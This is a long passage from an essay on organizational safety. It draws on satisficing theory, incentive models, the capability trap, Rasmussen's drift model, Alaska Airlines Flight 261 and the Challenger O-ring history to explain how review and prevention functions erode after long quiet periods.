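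A deliberate cut, by contrast, is based on a calculation. In the example, one reviewer raises the catch rate by 8 points, which prevents 0.016 accidents a year, or one in about 62 years. Removing that reviewer saves money on average only if an accident costs less than about 62 annual salaries. The cut might be sensible if the accident is a minor data leak, but almost certainly not if it is a string of patient deaths. A manager could make this comparison and rightly conclude that ten reviewers were too many. In satisficing nobody makes it, because the lack of accidents makes it seem unnecessary.

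Box-ticking means completing the record of a check without doing the work that would find a problem. A team can satisfice without box-ticking. For example, the five remaining reviewers might read every record they sign but sign fewer, or read carefully but have no time to follow up on anything odd. But if the standard is a number of signatures, satisficing can lead to box-ticking, because signing an unread record also meets it.

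### Good enough by what measure?

One defense of satisficing is that attention is scarce and looking for the best option takes effort. An organization that tried to perfect every function would finish none of its work. Simon illustrated this with chess. A sequence of eight moves by each player allows about 10^24 legal variations, far too many for anyone to examine. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he had to study fewer than 100 lines in each of two positions.

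Simon also worked out the best price for a homeowner to set each day, which equals the amount the owner can expect to get if the house does not sell that day. But calculating it requires almost complete information about future offers. Most people would instead start with a high price and adjust it as offers come in. Simon considered this a perfectly good way to behave.

The objection is right about satisficing in general, but both examples depend on quick and relevant feedback. The owner can see from each offer how much money he would receive, which is what he cares about. A chess player can check whether a move leads to a won position. Simon also required that the minimum be set "reasonably". The review team's managers care about whether the team would stop a serious problem, but they judge it by whether an accident happened, and in most years that depends on whether a problem came up at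 all. Aiming for the best accident record would not help them, since they already have it.

How high a standard should be also depends on what it measures. Earlier work had found that the aspiration level that led to the best long-run performance was lower in more turbulent environments. Denrell and Marengo (2025), in *Absolute, average‐based, and rank‐based aspirations*, used a mathematical model to show that this need not hold when people judge themselves against others. The best level may rise with turbulence if the standard is a rank, and may stay the same if the standard is the group's average.

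Managers can keep satisficing but change the measure they use to decide whether the team is doing well enough. Suppose the team faces twenty seeded tests a year and has to catch the planted problem in at least seventeen. A team at full strength would have about a 98% chance of passing each year. A team shrinking by one person a year, as in the table, would have about a 73% chance of failing at least once by the end of the second year and a 97% chance by the end of the third. These figures assume that the planted problems are as hard to spot as real ones. If they are easier, the team could pass while missing real problems.

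### Evidence from railroads, airlines and rockets

Researchers have tested aspiration-level theory on safety mainly in industries with visible accidents, because they need failures they can count. In *Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, Baum and Dahlin (2007) studied accident costs at the largest US freight railroads (Class 1) from 1975 to 2001. They asked whether a railroad benefited more from its own experience or from that of other railroads, and whether this depended on how its accident rate compared with its aspiration levels.

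When a railroad's accident rate was far from its aspiration levels, it benefited less from its own operations and accidents and more from those of other railroads. Near those levels, the pattern reversed. Baum and Dahlin took this as support for the idea that organizations close to their aspiration levels refine what they already do, while those far from them search more widely.

This pattern would be worrying for a function like the review team. In a long quiet period, such a team is almost exactly at its standard of zero accidents. If it behaves as the railroads did, it will rely mostly on its own experience. Even a railroad close to its standard had accidents of its own to learn from, but the review team has almost none. Applying the finding to a review team goes well beyond the data, however, because freight railroads have enough accidents to compare one year with another.

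Dahlin and Baum (2025) returned to the same industry and period in *My Accident or Yours?* and found that railroads learned more from other railroads' accidents than from their own. Much of this learning came through outside agencies that investigated accidents and made recommendations, and through the regulations that followed. The railroads learned more from recommendations than from analyses. This suggests that an outside body could raise the review team's aspiration level without the team having an accident of its own, by investigating a failure at another organization and telling every similar team what to change.

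*Safe or Profitable?* (Gaba and Greve, 2019) examined whether airlines changed their fleets after accidents, which provides evidence about how a safety shortfall competes with other goals. Rich airlines were less ready to replace models with poor safety records, even though they could better afford the expense. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Airlines Manage Conflicts Between Profits and Safety* reports that, among airlines with above-average safety records, those with low profits increased their aircraft sales by 55% after an accident that left an aircraft permanently unfit to fly, compared with 29% for those with high profits.

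Gaba and Greve's explanation for the difference is that managers of a struggling airline fear another accident could put it out of business, while managers of a prosperous one expect it to survive a scandal. The result fits the theory because a visible failure led to action, but the strength of the reaction also depended on how threatened the managers felt. The weaker reaction at profitable airlines does not mean they were less safe. They generally had better safety records to begin with, and selling aircraft is only one way to respond to an accident.

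American airlines were most likely to have accidents when their financial results were close to target, according to Brigham Young University's account of a study by Peter Madsen, who taught there. For every 10% by which results differed from the target, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. Madsen studied 133 airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 recorded accidents that ranged from fatal crashes to a baggage cart hitting a plane. The pattern held when he repeated the analysis with 5,829 less serious incidents.

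Madsen thinks that people take more risks when a goal is within reach, often without realizing it. That fits a company where safety seems satisfactory and attention has moved to a financial target it might just miss. But Madsen also found that the airlines furthest below their targets were safer, whereas a simple version of satisficing would predict that they were in the most danger, since they have the strongest reason to look for savings. INSEAD Knowledge, however, refers to good evidence that airlines' safety records worsen when profits are low, and Madsen himself described earlier findings on profits and safety as contradictory.

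Madsen and Desai (2010) found that organizations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failures than from successes, and that the knowledge they gained from failures faded more slowly. This counts against the prediction that one quiet year is enough to end the search after an accident. It also suggests that an organization with nothing but successes learns less and forgets sooner. However, a successful launch still tests the rocket, whereas a quiet year may not test the review team at all. Launch failures are also hard to conceal (University of Colorado Denver, *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success*, 2010).

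Most of these results are correlations in historical records, and researchers who visit organizations tend to be more doubtful that they learn from failure. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* contrasts archival studies, which largely find that organizations do learn, with fieldwork, which suggests that "almost any result on learning from failure is surprising". Part of the difference may be that archives contain failures such as train wrecks and lost rockets, which are recorded whether or not the organization wants to learn from them.

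## Asymmetric feedback: visible costs and unseen benefits

Even managers who are satisfied with a safety function must decide every year how much to spend on it, and they learn far more about its costs than about the harm it prevents. Feedback is asymmetric when people see the costs of a task at once, but its benefits are unseen, late or credited to something else. Managers who get this kind of feedback may keep finding reasons to weaken a safety function even when they want it to work.

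### What reaches the manager

The review team's ten salaries appear in the accounts every month, while no account records the accidents it prevents.

The team's false alarms are also more visible than the problems it misses. A manager learns of a missed problem only if it causes harm that someone traces back to the team. Suppose that once a month the team stops a piece of work that turns out to be harmless. Over three years, the manager will hear about 36 false alarms, each from an annoyed colleague, and probably about no real catches. A real catch can also look like a false alarm, since in both cases the team stopped the work and nothing bad happened. Telling them apart requires investigating what would have happened if the work had continued.

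Reviewers can please their colleagues by becoming more lenient. This might cut false alarms from twelve a year to six but lower the catch rate from 95% to 85%. Colleagues would notice the six fewer delays within the year, while the lower catch rate would allow one extra accident every fifty years on average.

People also tend to look for causes close in time and place to the effect, as Repenning and Sterman (2001) point out in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. If a reviewer holds up a product launch for two weeks, everyone knows why it was late. If the following year passes quietly, people can credit good engineers or good luck, or decide the danger was exaggerated. The title comes from an engineer at a car company who was explaining why his employer rewarded last-minute rescues more than prevention.

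### Paying for the task that can be counted

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed mathematically why offering a bonus for more effort can backfire when a job has two tasks and the employer can measure only one. Their example was a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which tests can measure, and higher-order thinking, which they assumed tests cannot. For a reviewer, the measurable task might be clearing records and the other might be following up on odd details.

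In the model, the worker puts effort t₁ into the measurable task and t₂ into the other, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer observes only t₁ plus some random error with variance σ², and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α per unit observed. The model also assumes that the worker will put some effort into both tasks without a bonus. The best bonus for the employer is then:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

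B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how much more burdensome one task becomes as the worker does more of the other. The worker's dislike of risk is r. The denominator reflects an older result that a bonus should be smaller when the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk. The numerator contains the effect of the second task. If the two tasks compete for the worker's energy, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should reduce the bonus to allow for the unmeasured work it displaces.

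Suppose that a reviewer on a fixed wage spends four hours a day clearing records and four following up on oddities, and that C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, so each extra hour of clearing displaces half an hour of follow-up. A bonus that raises clearing to eight hours then cuts follow-up to two. The reviewer now works ten hours a day and clears twice as many records, so the bonus seems to work. But if an hour of follow-up is worth more than twice as much as an hour of clearing, the best bonus is below zero, and the employer would do better to pay a fixed wage than to reward speed.

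The shift is more abrupt if the worker cares only about total hours, not how they are divided. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then draws all effort away from the other task. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this version to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A contractor who hurried for the bonus would neglect details that the homeowner cannot easily specify. Such clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can set and monitor quality standards. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would nullify the deadline.

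In the model, an employer has two remedies. It can weaken or remove the bonus for the measured task, or it can split the work into separate jobs, giving the tasks that are hardest to measure to one person and the easiest to another. After the split, it can offer strong bonuses for the measurable job without drawing effort away from the other. This supports having a dedicated review team on fixed pay rather than asking production staff to check their own work while they earn bonuses for output. But separation has limits, because a reviewer's speed and care apply to the same record and the employer can't assign them to different people.

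A separate team also leaves the same problem for the manager who divides money and staff between production and review. That manager has two tasks, only one of which is measurable. If the manager's own bonus depends on budgets and delivery dates, the model predicts that resources will move away from review, just as the reviewer's hours did. The formula also requires the employer to know B₂, the value of the unmeasured work, and a manager who has never seen the team catch anything has little basis for estimating it.

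### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman described how the same shift can reinforce itself over several years. They drew on more than a dozen case studies of companies that had tried to improve how they worked. In their model, the output of a process depends on the hours people work and on the capability of the process, which includes the condition of the equipment, the skill of the staff and the quality of the procedures. Capability builds up slowly through training, maintenance and improvement, and it erodes without them.

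When output falls short of its target, managers can press people to work harder. A 20% longer working week may raise output by 20%, but only while the overtime lasts. Repenning and Sterman call this the Work Harder loop, because the shortfall creates pressure that raises output and closes the shortfall. In the Work Smarter loop, managers respond by improving the process itself. An hour spent removing the cause of a defect makes every later hour more productive. But some improvements fail, and the benefit takes months to appear for something simple like a machine's yield and can take several years in product development.

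Production and improvement compete for the same hours, which creates the Reinvestment loop. When a process improves, it meets its targets more easily, which leaves people more time to improve it further. When it gets worse, people have to spend more hours on production, so they have less time to improve it and it gets worse still.

In most organizations, this loop is a vicious cycle rather than a virtuous one because of another loop, the Shortcuts loop. Supervisors who skip scheduled maintenance gain production time immediately. The machines keep running for a while, so output rises and maintenance costs fall. By the time breakdowns increase, output is falling short again and supervisors have even less time for maintenance. Repenning and Sterman call the combination of the two loops the capability trap.

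Managers in the trap tend to overestimate how much time their staff had been wasting. Suppose they press each employee for six more hours of productive work a week. Employees find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing, and four by skipping training and improvement work. The managers see output rise by six hours' worth and conclude that their staff had been wasting six hours, three times the true figure. When output later drops, they blame more slacking and apply more pressure. Employees make the error worse by hiding their shortcuts. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped someone else's defects would come to light first.

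The review team could fall into the same trap. If it skipped training, stopped discussing difficult cases and stopped updating its list of warning signs, it would clear more records that month. In a factory, neglect eventually lowers the output that managers measure, which ends the grace period. But the review team's neglect lowers its catch rate, which nobody measures, so the grace period can last until a serious problem gets past the team.

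Public infrastructure partly fits this pattern. *The Capability Trap*, by Landry and Sterman, notes that defects can accumulate in equipment without giving any signal that would prompt a repair. Its examples include the Washington, DC, metro, whose general manager from 2007 to 2010 recalled that two-thirds of the people booked for safety training would not show up because their managers wanted them for something more important. In January 2015 a passenger died of smoke inhalation during a tunnel fire, and federal inspectors that year found missed maintenance and grime in the ventilation shafts. After a similar fire in March 2016, the metro closed the whole system for 29 hours. Landry and Sterman offer their examples as an initial assessment, and budget limits or poor management could produce a similar history without the full set of feedback loops.

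### Getting out of the trap

In 1991, the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Repenning and Sterman trace the problem to the kind of cost-cutting that followed the 1973 oil crisis. Broken equipment had to be repaired, so managers who needed savings cut preventive maintenance instead. This led to more breakdowns, which took mechanics away from the remaining preventive work.

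A team at Du Pont turned a computer model of this process into a role-playing game. Players who cut planned maintenance did well at first, but then their plants deteriorated. Those who invested in it had higher costs and more downtime before their results improved. About 1,200 people had played by the end of 1992. At plants that adopted the program, the average time between pump failures rose by 12% with each doubling of operating experience, compared with 5% at 23 similar plants that did not. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at the plants that adopted it and rose by 7% at the others. Plants were not assigned at random, so those that joined may have been better run or more eager to change.

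BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, began using the game in 1994, after cost cuts in the 1980s had led to the same spiral. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, which the managers had learned to expect. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their earlier level. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years. BP had announced that it would close the refinery, but in 1998 another company agreed to buy it for $215 million and keep it open. Much of the evidence on Lima comes from people involved in the program, though pump failures are hard to misjudge.

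*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) compares a successful and an unsuccessful improvement effort led by the same executive at an American carmaker, drawing on 64 interviews with 56 people. The first effort cut the time needed to make a product from about fifteen days to less than one, which let the company cancel two of five planned plants. The second introduced a new product development process that was supposed to raise throughput by 50% in two years, but it achieved little. Managers blamed undisciplined engineers, while the engineers said they had to learn the new tools on top of their normal work, and some described days from seven in the morning to eight at night. The pilot factory had halved its production time within a year, whereas improvements in product development take much longer to show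 benefits. This difference in delay fits the theory, although two cases cannot rule out other explanations.

At Du Pont, prevention work reduced breakdowns, which made the work look less necessary. A member of the team had predicted that as soon as the problems declined, "people will be taken away from the effort" and the problems would return. Company-wide cuts later weakened the program.

### Why disaster follows only occasionally

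Many companies sacrifice long-term investment to protect their short-term earnings and still seem to do well. *Making the Numbers?* (Rahmandad, Repenning and Henderson, 2014) presents a model to explain why. It cites a survey in which 78% of managers admitted giving up some long-term value for smoother earnings.

Capability in the model follows a simple equation:

dC/dt = ρe − C/τ

C is capability, e is the effort a company puts into building it, ρ is how productive that effort is, and τ is how long capability lasts on average without upkeep. In the simulated version, revenue depends equally on capability and on the effort spent directly on earning revenue, so the best long-run policy is to divide effort evenly between building capability and earning revenue directly.

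Suppose τ is five years and a company moves all its effort into earning revenue. In the table, capability and revenue are both 100 before the change.

| Years since investment stopped | Capability | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 141 |
| 1 | 82 | 128 |
| 2 | 67 | 116 |
| 3 | 55 | 105 |
| 4 | 45 | 95 |
| 5 | 37 | 86 |

Revenue stays above its old level for about three and a half years. A manager who ended all investment and left after three years would exceed that level every year but leave the company with little more than half its former capability.

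Real managers rarely go so far. In the model, they shift effort toward revenue when it falls short and back again when it recovers, and the outcome depends on how strongly they react. If they react cautiously, the company always recovers. If they react more aggressively, the company recovers only if its capability is above a tipping point, where it still invests enough during the shortfall to outpace erosion. Below that point, low capability reduces revenue so much that managers keep cutting investment, which lowers capability further and pushes the company toward failure.

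The tipping point is hard to see in advance. In one simulation, a company whose managers reacted fairly aggressively survived a temporary 25% shock to its revenue but collapsed after a 30% shock. Revenue followed a similar path at first in both cases. A manager who survives a mild downturn by cutting training will probably cut more in the next one because it worked before, and each success brings the company closer to the tipping point. Aggressive companies that survive also have smooth earnings and tend to have been lucky, which makes them "a very tempting role-model for aspiring managers".

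Rahmandad and colleagues thus explain both why studies of earnings often find good results and why disasters occasionally happen. Their simulations show that this pattern can arise, but not how many real companies are close to a tipping point. Managers in the model get a late warning when revenue falls, but they would get none if a safety function failed without affecting revenue.

Managers can also erode capability while sincerely looking for the right workload. Rahmandad and Repenning (2016), in *Capability erosion dynamics*, studied two software development organizations that diverged despite similar technology and settings, and named the mechanism the "adaptation trap". Managers adjust the workload a little at a time based on the results they see, and systematically overload their staff. Rahmandad's *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, which draws on seventy interviews about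 two products at a large technology company, shows the delay that makes this possible. Adding features to the next release brings visible progress immediately, but the extra bugs reach customers only after the release. Fixing them then takes developers away from the next version, so a higher workload can look sustainable until the fixes are needed. One of the two products started well but came to suffer from delays and poor quality, while the other came out on time.

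### Rare events in decisions from experience

Experience is a poor guide to rare losses even when outcomes are immediate and nobody has a reason to hide them. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared people who read the odds of two options with people who had to discover them. The second group could click on two buttons as often as they liked, seeing one possible outcome per click, before making a single choice that counted. They typically stopped after about 15 clicks.

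In one choice, people could take a certain loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average. The certain loss was chosen by 64% of the people who read the odds, but by only 28% of those who had learned about the options by clicking. People who read about a rare event tend to give it too much weight, while people who learn from experience tend to act as if it were less likely than it is.

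Much of this could be luck in sampling. Someone who clicks on the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that such gaps in people's samples explain the difference, while Barron and Ursino (2013) argued in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that people underweight rare events more than sampling error explains. Either explanation is bad for the review team. A manager who stays for three years will probably see no serious problem, and so has the same kind of incomplete sample.

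Repeated choices resemble an annual safety budget more closely than single choices do. In one experiment, people chose again and again between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, which cost the same on average. At first they preferred the certain loss, but within five rounds of feedback they had switched to the gamble. The certain loss is like paying the review team's salaries every year, and the gamble is like going without the team, which in most years would cost nothing extra. Laboratory losses are tiny and the choices take seconds, and a manager, unlike the participants, can read accident reports from elsewhere. But people switched even though they had been told the odds at the start, which suggests that the effect of a single briefing on the risk may not last through a few years without an accident.

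### Voters and disaster preparedness

Governments face a similar problem with floods and storms. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, combined data on American natural disasters, government spending and election returns, and found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness reduced future damage by about $15.

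Disaster relief is visible because it brings news coverage, checks and grateful recipients. But when a levee holds during a storm, residents may never learn that it prevented a disaster. Preparedness received just 3% of federal disaster-related spending from 1985 to 2010, according to Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021).

Survey research described by Route Fifty found that people with medium or high exposure to disasters were no more willing to pay for preparedness than people with little exposure. The researchers blamed opposition on missing or mistaken information about what preparedness achieves compared with relief. Flood victims see the damage and the relief, but they don't see how much less damage there would have been with a better levee.

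Later work disputes how indifferent voters are. 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found public support for preparedness that legislators typically underestimate. This need not contradict the election results, because people can favor preparedness when surveyed and still fail to reward a politician for work they never noticed. If legislators also misjudge what voters want, some of the neglect comes from their beliefs, and publicizing preparedness work might be enough to reduce that neglect.

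### Insurance, liability and reputation

Prevention is often rewarded. Insurers give discounts, courts award damages, and customers avoid companies with bad records. Managers can also see for themselves whether prevention works when failures are frequent. The Lima refinery had more than 640 pump failures in 1991, so its managers could tell within months whether better maintenance was helping. Judging whether prevention works against rare failures takes someone who sees more of them than a single manager does.

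An insurer may be able to detect the benefit of a larger review team, which no single company could learn from its own record. Suppose it covers 500 companies with review teams like the one in the example, half with ten reviewers who stop 95% of problems and half with five who stop 55%. The first group will have two or three accidents a year on average and the second more than twenty. The insurer would notice the difference within a year or two and could charge companies with smaller teams more. Premiums based only on each company's own accidents would barely differ between the groups, because most companies in both would have none.

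The discount also has to be large enough. Cutting a team from ten to five saves five salaries a year and adds 0.08 accidents. If an accident costs the insurer 100 salaries, a fair premium rises by eight salaries and the cut no longer pays. The higher premium deters the cut only if it comes out of the same budget as the reviewers' pay, and if the insurer can tell ten careful reviewers from ten who sign whatever they receive. Insurance without such checks can weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the argument that homeowners with fire insurance have too little reason to prevent fires, so a government might sensibly subsidize fire extinguishers.

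Liability depends on victims finding out who harmed them, and a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose an accident does 500 salaries' worth of damage but the company is worth only 50. The cut from ten reviewers to five then adds 40 salaries a year in expected harm, while the owners save five and expect to lose only four. A larger company would have more to lose, but it might not have to pay until long after the manager who made the cuts had left. Unless the company can recover past bonuses or hold the manager responsible in some other way, the threat of liability may have little effect on the manager's decision.

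Reputation protects customers best when they can recognize harm and go elsewhere, as they can when a restaurant makes them ill. It protects them only weakly against harm they cannot trace. Even the risk of a public accident may not deter a company that expects to survive one, as the example of the profitable airlines suggests.

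## How standards loosen after repeated success

Pressure to save money or effort can leave a safety function with fewer people, and it can also change what everyone regards as safe. Suppose two reviewers must read every unusual record, but in one busy week the team lets one reviewer do it. If nothing goes wrong, using one reviewer may become the habit and later the rule. Any shortcut the team takes in the next busy week then starts from that looser standard.

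### Rasmussen's model

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen gave the best-known account of this movement in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He described everyday work as moving within a space with three boundaries. If work crosses the economic boundary, the organization fails financially. If it crosses the workload boundary, the staff have more to do than they will accept. If it crosses the safety boundary, they may lose control of the hazard.

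People have some freedom in how they do their jobs, and they keep trying small variations. Rasmussen compared these to Brownian motion, the random jostling of molecules in a gas. But managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier ways to work, and both pressures gradually move work toward the safety boundary without anyone intending it.

Managers can see from the accounts how close they are to the economic boundary, and tired staff can tell when they are near the limit of their workload. The safety boundary has no comparable signal. If crossing it can't be reversed, an accident may be the first clear sign of where it is.

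Layers of protection make the boundary of safe operation even harder to find, because people can breach one layer without any immediate effect. How far one department can safely go then depends on what the others have done. Suppose two independent checks each stop 90% of problems, so one problem in 100 gets past both. If each department relaxes its check to 70% because it trusts the other, nine in 100 get through. Rasmussen's example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had made decisions about its design, cargo, passengers, berths and timetable at different times, each trying to save money or time. They could not easily see how their decisions combined, though investigators could work it out afterwards.

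Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people tend to adapt by using up the extra room. Safety campaigns push work back from the boundary of safe operation, but only for as long as they continue. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it, since this may be safer than relying on a large margin that wears away unpredictably. To make the boundary visible to the review team, a manager would need to know how the share of problems it catches changes with workload.

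### Simulating the drift

In 2021 Morrison and Wears turned Rasmussen's model into a computer simulation. *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance* (Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulation and extends it to shipping. In the model, an organization does not know where the safety boundary is, so it sets a margin some distance in front of its best guess. When work drifts past this margin without an accident, managers push it back, but they also conclude that the new position was acceptable and move the margin closer to the boundary. Work now seems further from danger, so the pressure to be careful falls and work can drift again.

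Managers' standard for efficiency also shifts. Once staff have worked more cheaply without an accident, managers treat the lower cost as normal and look for further savings. In Rasmussen's drawing, pressure to cut costs and save effort pushes work toward the boundary of safe operation. The simulation adds a warning line that can move, so an organization can approach the boundary while believing it has stayed a safe distance away.

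Nizar and his colleagues simulated two versions of a shipping company 100 times each. In one, managers ashore did not know about all the shortcuts that crews took at sea. In the other, they knew about all of them and took them into account.

| Simulated period | Average accidents if managers miss some shortcuts | Average accidents if managers see them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 |
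| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 |

Making the shortcuts visible reduced accidents by about 40% over the longer periods. Practice still drifted, and the accident rate roughly doubled after the first year in both versions. The rate then stayed nearly level, at about 0.9 accidents a year in the version with hidden shortcuts, presumably because accidents and near misses pushed work toward safer practice about as strongly as other pressures pushed it toward riskier practice. These quantities come from assumptions and have no real units, so they show how the mechanism could work but not how often an actual fleet would have accidents.

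Regulators can loosen their standards in the same way, so progress against common failures can weaken protection against rare disasters. *When operators and regulators fall into a confidence trap* simulates an industry in which common failures become rarer as engineers learn to prevent them. The regulator then sees less risk, trusts the operator more and agrees to smaller safety buffers. With fewer failures to prompt revisions, the industry also updates its standards less often, even as new materials and uses make them less relevant.

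### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

Standards loosened in similar steps at Alaska Airlines. In January 2000, one of its MD-80s crashed into the Pacific after a mechanism in its tail failed. A nut moved up and down a long screw to adjust the tail, and without enough grease the nut's thread wore away. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces how the time between greasings grew.

In the mid-1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing the screw every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1985 the interval was 700 hours, and it rose to 1,000 in 1987, 1,200 in 1991 and 1,600 in 1994. In 1996 it was changed to eight months, or about 2,550 flight hours at Alaska Airlines. No single change did more than about double the interval, but together they made it more than seven times as long.

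The airline also measured how much the thread had worn, a check that could catch the effects of poor greasing. The manufacturer recommended this check every 3,600 hours. Alaska Airlines lengthened the interval from about 5,000 hours in 1985 to 6,400 in 1988 and 9,550 in 1996, so it weakened two defenses against the same failure. In 1997 mechanics found the wear on the accident aircraft exactly at the permitted limit. After a second, more favorable measurement, they returned it to service without replacing the part. Nobody required mechanics to record these measurements, so no one could follow the trend.

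Dekker stresses that these changes broke no rules, and that the regulator agreed to the longer intervals between wear checks. Before 1985, going beyond 2,500 hours without a wear check might have counted as an incident, but by 1996 it was part of the schedule. Near-miss reporting can't reveal this kind of drift if staff no longer see the practice as unusual.

### Challenger's O-rings

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalization of deviance from her study of the Challenger disaster. She describes how technical experts at NASA "defined risk away" by repeatedly treating unexpected damage as normal. They noticed the damage, discussed it and found reasons to accept it. When the next flight returned safely, they seemed to have been right.

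NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the booster rockets, started from the standard that no hot gas would reach the rubber O-rings. In a 1977 test, pressure opened the joint between two booster segments, although Thiokol had predicted that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of a catastrophic failure. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to either.

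Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup. In 1982, after further tests, managers at Marshall accepted that the backup might not seal once pressure in the motor reached 40% of its expected maximum. They removed the joint from the list of parts with redundant protection, but briefings in February 1985 still called the second ring redundant.

Before each launch, NASA held a series of reviews that ended with one for headquarters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident went through the records flight by flight to see how participants had described the damage. The table gives some of the main steps. Field joints connected the segments of a booster, and one failed on Challenger. Nozzle joints, at the bottom of the booster, had a different design.

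| Flight | Damage found afterwards | Description at later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 2, November 1981 | Erosion 0.053 inches deep in a field joint | Not discussed before the next flight |
| 10, February 1984 | Erosion about 0.04 inches deep in a field joint and a nozzle joint | "Acceptable" |
| 12, August 1984 | Erosion in both kinds of joint, and soot behind a main O-ring for the first time | "Allowable" |
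| 15, January 1985 | Hot gas past the main O-rings in two field joints and both nozzle joints | "Acceptable risk" |
| 17, April 1985 | Erosion 0.171 inches deep in a nozzle joint, and damage to its backup ring | "Closed" |
| 20, August 1985 | Erosion 0.064 inches deep in a nozzle joint | "Within experience base" |
| 23, November 1985 | Erosion in both nozzle joints, and hot gas past one main ring | No anomalies reported to headquarters |

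At the reviews in March 1984, engineers presented an analysis that put the greatest possible erosion at 0.090 inches, and a test in which a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had sealed at three times the motor's pressure. Until then, any erosion had been a departure from the design. Afterward, managers could accept erosion within a calculated limit, and discussion moved from why gas was reaching the rings to how much damage the rings could survive.

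The damage on flight 17 was nearly twice that limit, although it was in a nozzle joint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told headquarters in July 1985 that the problem was closed. His solution was to test the seals at a higher pressure before launch. He also gave, for the first time, a reason for accepting damage to a backup ring. By September, reviews described erosion as "within experience base". Under that standard, damage was acceptable if it was no worse than what an earlier flight had survived.

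The managers' confidence had some basis, since the deepest erosion in any field joint before Challenger was the 0.053 inches on flight 2, and maximum depth showed no upward trend after that. But maximum depth didn't measure how often hot gas got past a ring, or under what conditions. Flight 15 launched with its O-rings at a calculated 53°F, the coldest so far. Its boosters showed the worst leakage of gas past the rings, and Thiokol told NASA that low temperature made such damage more likely. The forecast for Challenger's launch was below freezing, well outside the experience managers had relied on.

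Even 24 flights without a disaster were weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, they could not rule out a loss rate of one flight in eight at 95% confidence, and that calculation assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones.

The launch schedule made it harder to learn from each flight. Nobody discovered the damage to flight 17 until late June 1985, after flight 18 had launched. Headquarters had asked for a review of the seals in March 1984 but did not require it to be finished before the next flight. By the time Mulloy asked to close that request in August 1985, nine more flights had taken place.

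On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol engineers warned that cold could stiffen the O-rings and lead to disaster. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, recounts how company executives and Marshall managers rejected calls for a delay. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who wanted to launch had once needed to show that it was safe, but by then people who wanted to wait needed to show that it was dangerous.

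This reversal of the burden of proof mattered because there were so few cold flights to learn from. The engineers could point to flight 15, but neither they nor their opponents could prove whether the seals would hold at a lower temperature. Because the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, this lack of data allowed it to go ahead, whereas a requirement to prove safety would have delayed it.

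*Power to Explore* reports the Presidential Commission's view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known about the danger in the joints, but did not warn senior officials or act quickly to reduce it. Vaughan puts less weight on individual misconduct. She describes competent people who sincerely believed the launch was safe, in an organization that kept giving them reasons to believe it. The records support parts of both accounts. Engineers discussed the damage openly and in detail at many reviews, which is hard to reconcile with a secret gamble. But less of this information reached higher levels. After flight 15, Marshall managers heard a long technical presentation, while headquarters received only two charts on the problem.

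### Columbia

On February 1, 2003, seventeen years after Challenger, the shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth. Insulating foam from the external fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and those shuttles had returned safely.

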